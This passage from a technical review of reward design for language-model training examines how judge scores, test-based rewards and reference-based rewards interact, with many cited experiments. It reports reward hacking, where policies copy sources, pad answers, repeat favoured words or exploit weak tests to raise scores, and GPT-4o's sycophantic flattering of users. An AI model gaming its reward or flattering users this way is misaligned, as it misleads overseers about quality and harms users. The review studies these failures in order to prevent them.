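In round one of the example, this filter removes nothing, because each step up the ranking adds both substance and polish. That changes when the policy reaches the limit $s + p = 6$, where any gain in substance requires giving up an equal amount of polish. The judge and the program then rank every pair in opposite orders, so the filter discards them all and training stops. Starting from (3,2), the policy can end with anywhere from just above 3 to about 4.3 units of substance, depending on which pairs it samples. The filter prevents a collapse but can't lead the policy to (6,0).

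The correction is stronger when the measurement overrides the judge's score. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (2025) did this for mathematics by using wrong answers that the judge had scored highly as the rejected examples in preference pairs, so the policy trained directly against the judge's mistakes. A single round of this training significantly improved mathematical reasoning, particularly when the base model was already strong. The researchers also ran three rounds in which they retrained the judge along with the policy, and six rounds in which they chose the pairs by checking answers. The six-round version performed about as well as reinforcement learning with much less computation.

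The idea of using only answer checks goes back to *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). Each round pairs a solution that passes a check of the final answer with one that fails, the same procedure that Rao and colleagues later studied. The method also adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the winning answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\!\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{|y^{+}|}\right]$$

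This term works like the anchor in Qian's essay experiment. Without it, DPO can lower its loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. The term was crucial to the method's results. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also used correctness to choose pairs over three rounds, and found that adding the term made performance worse. So even when verdicts are reliable, it remains unclear how best to train on them.

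The same study supports sampling more answers when a check can sort them. Gemma-1.1-it-7B solved 49.2% of MATH benchmark problems with six samples per prompt and 51.2% with twelve, but thirty samples gave no further gain.

### Keeping judge-based training short

A schedule limits how long the policy can exploit the judge:

$$r_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} m(x,y) & t \le T_1 \\ m(x,y) + q(x,y) & T_1 < t \le T \end{cases}$$

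Here $t$ counts training steps. The table's version of the example is harsher because it drops the measurement in the second phase. The program first brings the policy to (6,0), and then each unit of substance the policy trades for polish lowers true quality by 1.25 points. The policy still ends up better than it started if it has traded less than 2.8 units when training stops.

The best-known use of such a schedule is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its predecessor was already trained with both rules and learned reward models, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a second stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. They used rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic, and added preference rewards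 only in the last 400 steps because they had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In the run they use to illustrate this, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

They also tried to remove known biases from the reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the 66,000 pairs.

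| Benchmark | Before the second stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual recall) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

General answers apparently improved without harm to mathematics or programming. But these figures cover the whole stage, including the 1,300 steps without preference rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of the last 400. Some of the gain may also reflect a judge's preferences, because the two largest gains are on benchmarks judged by a language model and the preference data came from prompts in Arena-Hard's format. The falling Codeforces curve is good evidence for limiting preference training, but it doesn't show that 400 steps is the right limit.

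Guo and colleagues write the total reward as a sum of reasoning, general and language terms, but the first two apply to different prompts. A mathematics answer gets a rule-based reward, and an essay gets a score from the reward model. The essay's reward includes no separate measure of substance to offset the reward model's preferences, so any protection against drift has to carry over from training on other prompts.

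How much the measured reward influences answers to prompts scored only by the judge depends on whether the policy treats both kinds of prompt the same way. Suppose the policy in the example must use the same mix of substance and polish everywhere. If a share $f$ of prompts rewards measured substance with $w = 1$ and the judge alone scores the rest, the best answer is (6,0) when $f > 0.6(1-f)$, that is, when $f$ exceeds 37.5%. A policy that can tell the two kinds apart could write (6,0) for mathematics and (0,6) for essays, however many mathematics problems it receives.

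The order of the phases may matter too. *iARCS* (2026) trains a model to arrange objects in 3D scenes using rewards written as programs. Training first on physical and functional quality, then adding task-specific requirements, worked better than using all the rewards from the start. DeepSeek-R1 similarly starts with the more widely applicable checks. However, the later rewards in *iARCS* were also programs, so the result doesn't show when to introduce a judge.

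### Teaching the judge with measured outcomes

Instead of competing with the judge, a measurement can help to correct it. The designers collect pairs for which a test or answer check determines the winner, and train the judge's scores $r_\phi$ on them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(y^{+},\,y^{-})}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^{+}) - r_\phi(x,y^{-})\big)\big], \qquad m(x,y^{+}) > m(x,y^{-}).$$

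In the example, one correct verdict that (3,2) beats (0,6) was enough to make (6,0) the judge's favourite. The program can supply that verdict even if it stops counting at $s = 3$, because it still ranks those two answers correctly. Adding this limited program to the reward led to (3,3), whereas training the judge on it leads to the best answer available, because the judge generalizes to answers that the program can't tell apart.

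This looks easy in the example because the judge weighs only two features. A neural network might learn something much narrower, such as penalising one particular phrase in the losing answer.

Moonshot AI used measured outcomes in this way to train Kimi K2 in 2025. For open-ended prompts such as creative writing, a critic compared pairs of the model's answers against written criteria, some of which were meant to discourage reward hacking. Throughout reinforcement learning, Moonshot updated the critic using the model's latest answers to prompts with checkable results. It hoped that better judgement on checkable tasks would carry over to open-ended ones.

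Updating the critic on current answers addresses the coverage problem, at least for checkable prompts. It is less certain to correct the critic's judgment of essays. Learning to spot false steps in proofs may help the critic spot false claims in essays, but it does little to help the critic judge whether a story is dull. Moonshot's account doesn't compare the method with a fixed critic, so it shows that the method is practical at scale but not how much it helps.

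*Cooper* (2025) provides more direct support on reasoning tasks. It updates the reward model and the policy together, relying on rules that are nearly always right when they mark an answer correct. In its experiments, updating the reward model during training reduced reward hacking and improved overall performance. The rules need a known answer, so the finding doesn't extend directly to open-ended work.

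A judge trained on measurements can sometimes replace those measurements for a while. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic predicts whether a proposed machine-learning idea will improve on the current result, so the experiment doesn't have to be run. In one test, the researchers froze a 35-billion-parameter critic and used the majority vote of its repeated verdicts as the only reward, giving +1 for a predicted improvement and −1 otherwise. On two tasks, the policy's performance generally improved with more training. In the part of the test that varied the number of votes, training lasted only 40 steps, which may be too short for the policy to start exploiting the critic's errors.

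Measured outcomes can also change a judge's instructions without changing its weights. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) gives a model reports of successful and failed runs and asks it to propose new criteria. A useful criterion describes an observable action that is common in the successes and rare in the failures. The prompt also lists failures that no existing criterion caught, and criteria that were triggered by almost every run and so did not help distinguish successes from failures.

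Rewriting a rubric does not always make the judge more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared a code-quality judge with expert labels on 54 repositories over six rounds of revision. Stricter definitions, score limits for known defects and extra reasoning steps did not help. The only improvement came from making the judge write its rationale before its score, which raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3 percentage points, or five repositories.

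### Measuring open-ended answers against references

All these methods need something to measure, which an essay or a letter may not obviously provide. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, construct a measurement from good example answers. For each prompt, a language model lists the key points in a reference answer and picks out short keywords for each. Let $K_z^j$ be the sequence of keywords for point $j$ in the reference, and $K_y^j$ the sequence of those keywords that appear in the policy's answer. The content reward is

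$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^j, K_y^j)}{\max(|K_z^j|, |K_y^j|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of points and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in both in the same order. With several references, each point uses the best match.

Suppose a reference for the question about the salty sea has the keywords *rain, rocks, rivers, salt*. An answer that mentions *rivers, rocks, salt* matches two of them in order, so it scores 2/4. An answer with all four in order that then repeats *salt* three more times scores 4/7, because the repetition increases the denominator. Other padding doesn't change the content reward. A second reward scores style with short programs that check features such as length and formatting. The total reward is the average of the two.

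The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and compared several rewards. No judge scored the answers during training. The table gives the average score on five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | 3B base | 3B chat | 7B base | 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 41.0 |
| Imitation of 100,000 references | 30.5 | – | 38.5 | – |
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | – | 31.6 | – |
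| Language-model judge with a checklist | 28.3 | – | 37.2 | – |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference-based content and style | 31.1 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 46.4 |

The reference-based reward did best for all four starting models. BLEU also compares an answer with a reference, but its scores were low, so the choice of what to measure mattered. The checklist judge was GPT-4o mini, which also produced the references and the programs, so the reference-based reward's advantage over that judge can't come from a more capable source of supervision.

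The size of the gain on open-ended requests is less clear. For the 7B base model, the method beat the reward model by 4.6 and 5.6 points on two benchmarks that test specific instructions, but by only 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on Arena-Hard. For the 7B chat model, the largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, at 3.8 points. Each result also comes from a single course of training, so the study doesn't show whether the method would prevent drift over repeated rounds. A policy that became better than its references would need better ones, because the reward penalises a response for replacing the reference's points with other good ones.

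*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) transforms an open-ended task into a related one whose result a program can check. Gemini 3.5 Flash, an outside judge, preferred the summaries of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting reward to the original model's in 79.8% of comparisons. The original model scored 52.3% under the same procedure. People did not rate the summaries.

### What happens when the measurement arrives later?

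The cleanest test would train a policy on a judge's verdicts for several rounds, then continue training two copies of it, adding a measured reward for only one. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison. Zhou's exact-match control comes close because it changed only the reward, but exact match replaced the judge from the first round.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) improved the training signal between rounds for agents that serve customers by calling software tools. The first version lowered the agent's average reward from 0.349 to 0.296. For the second, the researchers removed training pairs when recorded annotations showed an error in the winning conversation or marked the losing action as correct. The selected model improved in all three customer-service areas they report. However, they also changed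 the prompts in the training pairs to match those the agent would see in use, and they name this as the first reason for the improvement, so the filter's own effect is unknown.

Training also remained unstable with cleaner pairs. Among 16 combinations of penalty strength, learning rate and training length, one second-round run reduced the banking score to 0.01, and another made the agent forget how to handle airline and retail requests. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that optimisation alone can make a self-training loop worse, even when the reward is sound.

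*iARCS* provides the best-controlled evidence on changing a reward in later rounds. A language model inspected failed scenes and revised the reward program during training. The researchers compared four versions on three tasks, using the same starting model and training budget, with three seeds each.

| Reward | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, never revised | 28.4 | 22.7 | 9.6 |
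| Revised, with no record of earlier versions | 35.3 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| Revised, with a record of earlier versions | 73.8 | 66.0 | 33.4 |
| Final version, used from the start | 69.1 | 61.8 | 32.2 |

Most of the benefit came from having a better reward, since training with the final version from the start worked nearly as well. Revision mattered because nobody had that version at the beginning. This supports correcting a reward between rounds, but all four versions were programs, so it doesn't show what happens when a reward combines measurement with a judge.

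A reward can also keep training stable without raising true quality. The language reward in DeepSeek-R1 measures the share of words in the intended language. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. The reward made the output easier to read but did not make the model better at solving problems.

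A measured reward term can make training look steadier than it is. In SCOPE, the total reward rose more smoothly than the part from the judge, because the format and search terms depended less on how hard the tasks were. Plotting each term separately would make this difference visible during training.

A reward based entirely on measurements can improve the average answer without improving the best ones. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model proposed changes to AI training code and was rewarded according to the results of running them. On one task, average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 passes through the training data. On another, the average error measure fell from 5.150 to 4.066 over 68 passes. But the best result in each pass fluctuated with no clear upward trend on either task. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same limit and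 adds that some promising ideas scored badly because the agent that ran them could not implement them. The better averages therefore reflected greater reliability rather than progress toward the goal of finding one exceptional idea.

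## When does a quantitative reward mislead as well?

A quantitative reward can mislead when it measures a stand-in for quality, when it measures only part of quality, or when designers combine it badly with other rewards. Training then teaches the policy to exploit the reward's errors, as it would a judge's. The damage varies widely, probably in part because some errors let the policy earn the reward on every prompt with a single trick.

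### When the number measures a stand-in

Retrieval-augmented generation systems look up source documents before they answer. Developers often use a reference-free judge to check whether the sources support an answer, and the number of words the answer shares with its sources is an easily computed substitute. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies on such word-overlap measures, and they learned to copy from their sources. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research abstracts, their accuracy averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Among twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

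The accuracy figures count only answers that a policy itself stated. Accuracy fell when copied text replaced an answer, but held up when the policy answered first and copied afterwards. Copying is also a poor way to write a conclusion for these questions. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) reports that only 49.3% of the content words in PubMedQA's written reference answers appear in the source abstract, so copying sentences from the abstract cannot supply the rest.

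A judge would not have caught the problem, because a source always supports a sentence copied from it. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation, also returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. The average faithfulness score omits these answers, so it can hide a decline.

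*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) explains the incentive with a short formula. Suppose the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported. If the policy copies a share $\rho$ of its sentences, the expected reward is

$$R(\rho) = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences that pass and $s_a$ is the share that pass among those the policy wrote itself. The checker passes copied sentences more often, so each sentence copied instead of written raises the expected reward by the same amount. If $s_c$ is 0.98 and $s_a$ is 0.85, a policy that moves from no copying to complete copying gains 0.13 without writing a single better sentence.

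In the experiment, ordinary GRPO raised the reward to 98.9 out of 100, but answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact matches with the reference answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The researchers then tried two defences. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier and the policy refused more questions. Penalising copying reduced it, but the policy refused 64.5% of the questions.

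Nagori's format penalty, designed to prevent gaming, made copying worse. Across six matched seeds, the copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the penalty. The penalty stopped changing beyond a certain point. GRPO ignores a deduction that every answer in a group shares, so word overlap may have decided which answers training reinforced.

### Counting approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The following month, OpenAI said several changes might have combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

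A thumbs-up is a user's impression of an answer, so a reward made from a million of them is still qualitative. More votes make the estimate of approval more precise, and with 100,000 ratings the standard error is at most 0.16 percentage points. But a precise approval rate for flattering answers doesn't measure whether their advice was sound. OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness. The automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically.

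### Fast kernels, slow training

A speed reward can mislead when designers time the wrong thing, even though speed looks harder to fake than approval. A GPU kernel is a small program that does one operation on a graphics chip. Its speed in isolation is easy to measure, but developers want faster training of a whole model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints results from an earlier study in which agents optimised 43 kernels for isolated speed. In 73.8% of the optimisations, the kernel became faster on its own but training did not, or the kernel failed the training test.

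This figure describes agents that searched over code for up to 100 steps, with no change to any model's weights. It is therefore evidence about selection by a measurement, not about a policy that drifts through training. The effect did grow with optimisation, as the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the isolated measure and the share that improved in real training widened from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

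The study classifies all these cases as reward hacking, which is too broad. If a kernel takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves 1% overall, and ordinary variation in timing can hide a saving that small. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) usefully distinguishes code that exploits loopholes in the measurement from correct but trivial code that brings no meaningful speedup.

### When the number leaves something out

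A measurement can be accurate and still omit something important. Zhao and colleagues give an example in a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On a separate set of tests, it handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features. But it also accepted many invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The original suite contained only valid programs, so a compiler that never reports an error could get full marks.

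The main *SpecBench* experiment tested this kind of omission on 30 programming tasks. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide, since it explained 21% of the variation.

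Rules that check an answer's form often don't check whether it is correct. *AVCORP* (2026) trained models to find hidden opponents in a game of deception, using the sum of five rule-based rewards. Four of the five reached their maximum during training. Two of those four could do so without the model identifying the opponents. One of these two rewarded the model for labelling every player good or evil, whether or not the labels were correct. *AVCORP* replaced both with rewards that compared the model's suspicions with the players' true roles.

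Training on a quantitative reward can raise average quality without improving the best result, as the execution rewards in *Continually self-improving AI* did for research ideas. This can happen when training also reduces the variation in quality. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the best of 100 ideas averages 2.51. If training raises the mean to 0.5 but narrows the standard deviation to 0.8, the best of 100 still averages $0.5 + 0.8 \times 2.51 \approx 2.51$.

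Success on the training problems can also fail to carry over to new ones. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 311 Python problems with unit tests as the reward. In a second run, they kept that reward and also trained the same weights to compare programs and repair faulty ones. The table gives each model's score on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems.

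| Run | Training pass rate | HumanEval | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 79.6% | – |
| Tests only, round 4 | 64.9% | 81.6% | 0.002 |
| Tests only, round 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 0.002 |
| With comparison and repair, round 1 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 0.0003 |
| With comparison and repair, round 5 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 0.082 |
| With comparison and repair, round 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 0.096 |

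In the second run, the training pass rate rose by ten points while the HumanEval score fell below its starting level. The extra tasks are a likelier cause than the unit tests, because the tests-only run reached a similar pass rate by round five without its HumanEval score falling below where it started. The evidence is thin, since each run used only one seed and the final drop equals about four HumanEval problems.

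### Faulty tests that did little harm

The best-controlled study of a faulty measurement found almost no effect on true ability. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each version had five seeds and 400 training steps, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

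The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out tasks, policies trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained with the weak ones, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results. Some of the apparent errors came from the tests, but nearly half of the 2,821 suspect programs Zhang audited were wrong. The policy was therefore rewarded for real bugs, but the share of rewarded bugs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same errors.

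*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests why these errors may have stayed contained. It trained a model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and some wrong ones. It kept the false-positive rate constant and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answers. Training suppressed these answers less as more problems shared them, and not at all when every problem did. Training on one prompt also changes the policy's answers to others, so an error loses probability when other prompts don't reward it, which doesn't happen if every prompt does.

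A bug that three tests fail to catch usually earns reward only on its own task, whereas copying the source raises word overlap on every question. This difference may matter more than the overall false-positive rate. However, Zhang's models were small and trained only briefly, and the multiplication experiment allowed only 100 possible answers per problem, so neither study rules out greater harm in longer runs.

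### When a sound measurement meets the wrong partner

Preference data often conflict with a separate measurement of the same answers. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, counted pairs in which the preferred answer did worse on a criterion such as brevity or correctness. The preferred answer was the longer one in 57% of pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, and the incorrect one in 71% of pairs of model-written answers to GSM8K problems. DPO learns from these conflicting pairs in the same way as from the rest.

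Liu and Yan propose a calculation to predict, before training, whether the conflicts will make the criterion worse:

$$\rho^{*} = \frac{(1-p)\,\overline{\Delta}_{\text{match}}}{p\,\overline{\Delta}_{\text{conf}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of conflicting pairs. In those pairs, the preferred answer is worse on the criterion by an average of $\overline{\Delta}_{\text{conf}}$. In the others, it is better by an average of $\overline{\Delta}_{\text{match}}$. A value below 1 predicts drift.

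Suppose the criterion is brevity, and the preferred answer is longer in 57% of pairs, by 300 characters on average, and shorter in the rest, by an average of 200. Then $\rho^{*}$ is $(0.43 \times 200)/(0.57 \times 300)$, or about 0.50. The CoDPO method would halve the weight of the conflicting pairs on average, reducing it most for the worst conflicts. If the shorter winners were shorter by 400 characters, $\rho^{*}$ would be just above 1 and CoDPO would use ordinary DPO, even though most pairs still conflict. CoDPO also adjusts the loss during training if the criterion keeps getting worse.

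The formula assumes that updates are small and that a given difference on the criterion has about the same effect in both kinds of pair. On six datasets, it still correctly predicted whether ordinary DPO would cause drift. CoDPO reduced drift on all four datasets in the main comparison and kept most of what DPO learned from the preferences. But CoDPO assumes the criterion is correct. If people prefer a longer answer because it contains a necessary warning, CoDPO gives less weight to a correct verdict.

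Multiplying rewards causes a different problem, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, encountered with a model that finds the files a coding agent needs to fix a bug. They tried three rewards:

| Version | What the reward scored | How efficiency entered | KL near step 900 (nats) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files and line numbers | Multiplied the reward | 0.31 | 0.641 | 0.486 |
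| 2 | Files and line numbers | Scaled the size of the update | 0.09 | 0.589 | 0.483 |
| 3 | Files only | Scaled the size of the update | 0.15 | 0.677 | 0.435 |

In version 1, a search that made more than four tool calls per turn lost part of its reward. A search that scored 0.8 with eight calls per turn received a reward of 0.4, less than the 0.5 received by a search that scored 0.5 with four calls. The model could therefore learn to prefer the worse search. Version 2 ranked searches by task score alone and used the number of calls only to scale how much the model learned from each search.

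The researchers conclude that the efficiency term should be applied to the update rather than the reward. Their comparison can't establish this, because the term also changed direction between versions. Version 1 penalised searches with more than four calls per turn, while version 2 reduced the updates from searches with fewer than four. Smaller updates would lower the KL divergence wherever the term appeared.

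Removing line numbers was easier to justify. The coding agent never used them, and many files in the training data had no correct line numbers, so the line score was often zero whatever the model did. With version 3, precision rose and recall fell, which suited a system where including an irrelevant file does more harm than missing a relevant one. The coding agent fixed 27.0% of 500 bugs with version 3's help and 25.8% without it, a difference of six bugs. With that help, it also used 19% fewer tokens on the bugs it fixed.

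A reward's weights can also make padding the safest choice. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to choose a sufficient set of items with nothing extra. The first reward gave 0.25 for a sufficient set and 0.20 for an exact one, along with smaller terms and credit for recall and precision, and the model padded its answers. The later reward gave 0.15 for a sufficient set and 0.50 for an exact one, and deducted 0.05 for each surplus item.

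Suppose the right set has two items, and the model is sure of one but can't tell which of two others is the second. Ignoring the small charge for each probe the model makes, the rewards are:

| Choice | First reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guess correctly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guess wrongly | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Average from guessing | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Include all three items | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Both rewards give the exact set the highest score, so checking only the best and worst answers would not have revealed the problem. Under the first reward, padding raises the expected score only when the model is unsure, which is common during training.

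*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) shows a similar weakness in the harmonic mean, a standard way to combine precision (the share of an answer's claims that are supported) with completeness. If a customer-support answer covers 20% of what it should, raising its precision from 50% to 100% lifts the harmonic mean only from 0.29 to 0.33. At 80% completeness, the same improvement lifts it from 0.62 to 0.89. An incomplete answer therefore earns little extra reward for leaving out invented facts. When the researchers gave precision more weight, the hallucination rate fell from 17.2% to 12.3%. Replacing a pass-or-fail rule check with weighted criteria reduced it further, to 8.1%, and raised the share of conversations that received a text answer from 78.2% to 89.3%.

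### Conditions for a useful measurement

Suppose the policy trains on the judge's score plus $w$ times a measurement, with $w$ above zero. For some change in the policy, let $\Delta q$, $\Delta m$ and $\Delta Q$ be the resulting changes in the judge's average score, the measurement and true quality. The combined reward discourages harmful changes if

$$\Delta Q < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta q + w\,\Delta m < 0.$$

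In the substance-and-polish example, any $w$ above 0.6 stopped the policy from trading substance for polish. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards implies that a measurement will rarely satisfy this condition for every possible change. In practice, the condition has to hold for the changes that training is likely to find.

The measurement must be independent of the judge, because if the measurement and the judge's score both rise when quality falls, a larger $w$ makes the problem worse. Running a measurement outside the judge doesn't guarantee independence. Nagori's overlap measures were simple programs, but they imitated the criteria that judges use and rewarded the same copying. Designers can test for independence by collecting answers that the judge wrongly accepted and checking whether the measurement rejects them.

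*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied a related separation to agents that rewrite their own software. The grade used to select each new agent was separate from the feedback agents received while working. Later agents exploited rewards less often on 38 held-out kernel tests, although the results don't show which rewrites were responsible.

The measurement must also cover the quality that is getting worse. Otherwise $\Delta m$ is zero, and no weight on the measurement will help. More tests of the same kind would not have fixed the compiler's test suite, which needed programs that should fail, or the release tests for GPT-4o, which needed a measure of sycophancy.

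Finally, the measurement must resist gaming, meaning the policy can't raise $m$ in a way that lowers quality. Zhang's audit checks for this before training and takes little compute. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how often wrong ones passed. That rate predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But sampling from the untrained model can miss a trick that the policy discovers later.

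Deliberate attacks on the scorer can find some of those tricks. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports that 8 of 39 apparent improvements came wholly or partly from a scorer that its developers later had to fix. The developers tested their verifier on known good results and planted bad ones, asked an independent reviewer to check it, and kept some data hidden from the agents.

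Making a measurement harder to game can also make it less useful for training. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) ran each query on altered copies of the database to catch queries that had returned the right result by luck. Policies trained with this stricter reward solved 8.4% of test questions under the strict check, compared with 11.7% for policies trained on a single database and 9.4% before reinforcement learning. A stricter test may produce more groups of answers in which every attempt fails, which give GRPO no training signal. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, that whether each of four automatic checkers of medical claims gave the policy a usable signal depended on how its scores were spread during training, not on its accuracy on a held-out test.

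## What else can limit drift or reveal it early?

For much open-ended work, no measurement captures enough of true quality to guide training. Designers can still change how training uses the judge's score, retrain the judge, or watch for signs that the score is diverging from quality. Experiments in 2026 suggest that such changes can delay a decline in quality and raise its peak, although most experiments relied on another language model to measure the improvement.

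### Penalising exploits as they appear

Designers usually can't list a reward model's weaknesses in advance, but a policy exposes them by repeating whatever scores well. Dynalize is a method that looks for these habits during training and subtracts a penalty for each one. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, define the reward at training step $t$ as

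$$r_t(x,y) = q(x,y) - \lambda\, n_t(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the reward model's score, $n_t$ counts the penalties on the current list that the answer triggers, and $\lambda$, the deduction for each one, is 0.5. The list changes as training proceeds:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores, the current penalties and which answers training is reinforcing.
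2. It proposes a penalty for an undesirable behaviour that seems to earn reward. The behaviour must appear in answers to at least two prompts.
3. Another check rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it.
4. A smaller model tests every training answer against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to a patient in a counselling conversation and writing short stories. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on human preferences between stories. To measure quality, they used two benchmarks that played no part in the reward, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for creative writing.

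| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Late average | Final score | Reward model's late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the reward model gave a higher score to the policy that the benchmark rated lower. By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A judge that scores one answer at a time has little basis for penalizing either pattern, since a single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless. Dynalize can detect the repetition because its proposer receives many answers at once.

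The penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it, as both Dynalize policies finished below their peaks. The substance-and-polish example shows why the list of penalties has to keep growing. If an answer loses 2 points for polish of 4 or more, the judge's favourite moves from (0,6) to just under the limit, near (2,4), and true quality rises from −1.5 to about 1. Adding another penalty for polish of 2 or more moves the favourite to about (4,2), with a true quality of 3.5. But a first penalty smaller than 1.2 would not have moved the favourite at all, because (0,6) beats (2,4) by that much on the judge's score. Baldo and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ for two reward models with very different score ranges, so the penalties may have been too weak in one task or too strong in the other.

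The benchmark scores are not fully independent of the method. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the main MindEval results, although Kimi K3 ranked the two policies in the same order. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was on the part of MindEval that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which many of the penalties target. Scores on the other four parts rose by only 0.19 to 0.35.

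An alternative is to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the exploits Dynalize had found and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model found mostly different exploits, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell.

This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, where new verdicts improved the reward model round after round. But Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and their new pairs added no fresh human judgement of overall quality, because the preferred answers had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model and trigger no penalties.

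Dynalize cannot act until a bad habit is common enough to appear in a small sample. It also only subtracts points, so it cannot raise the scores of good answers that the reward model underrates.

### Stopping one preference from dominating

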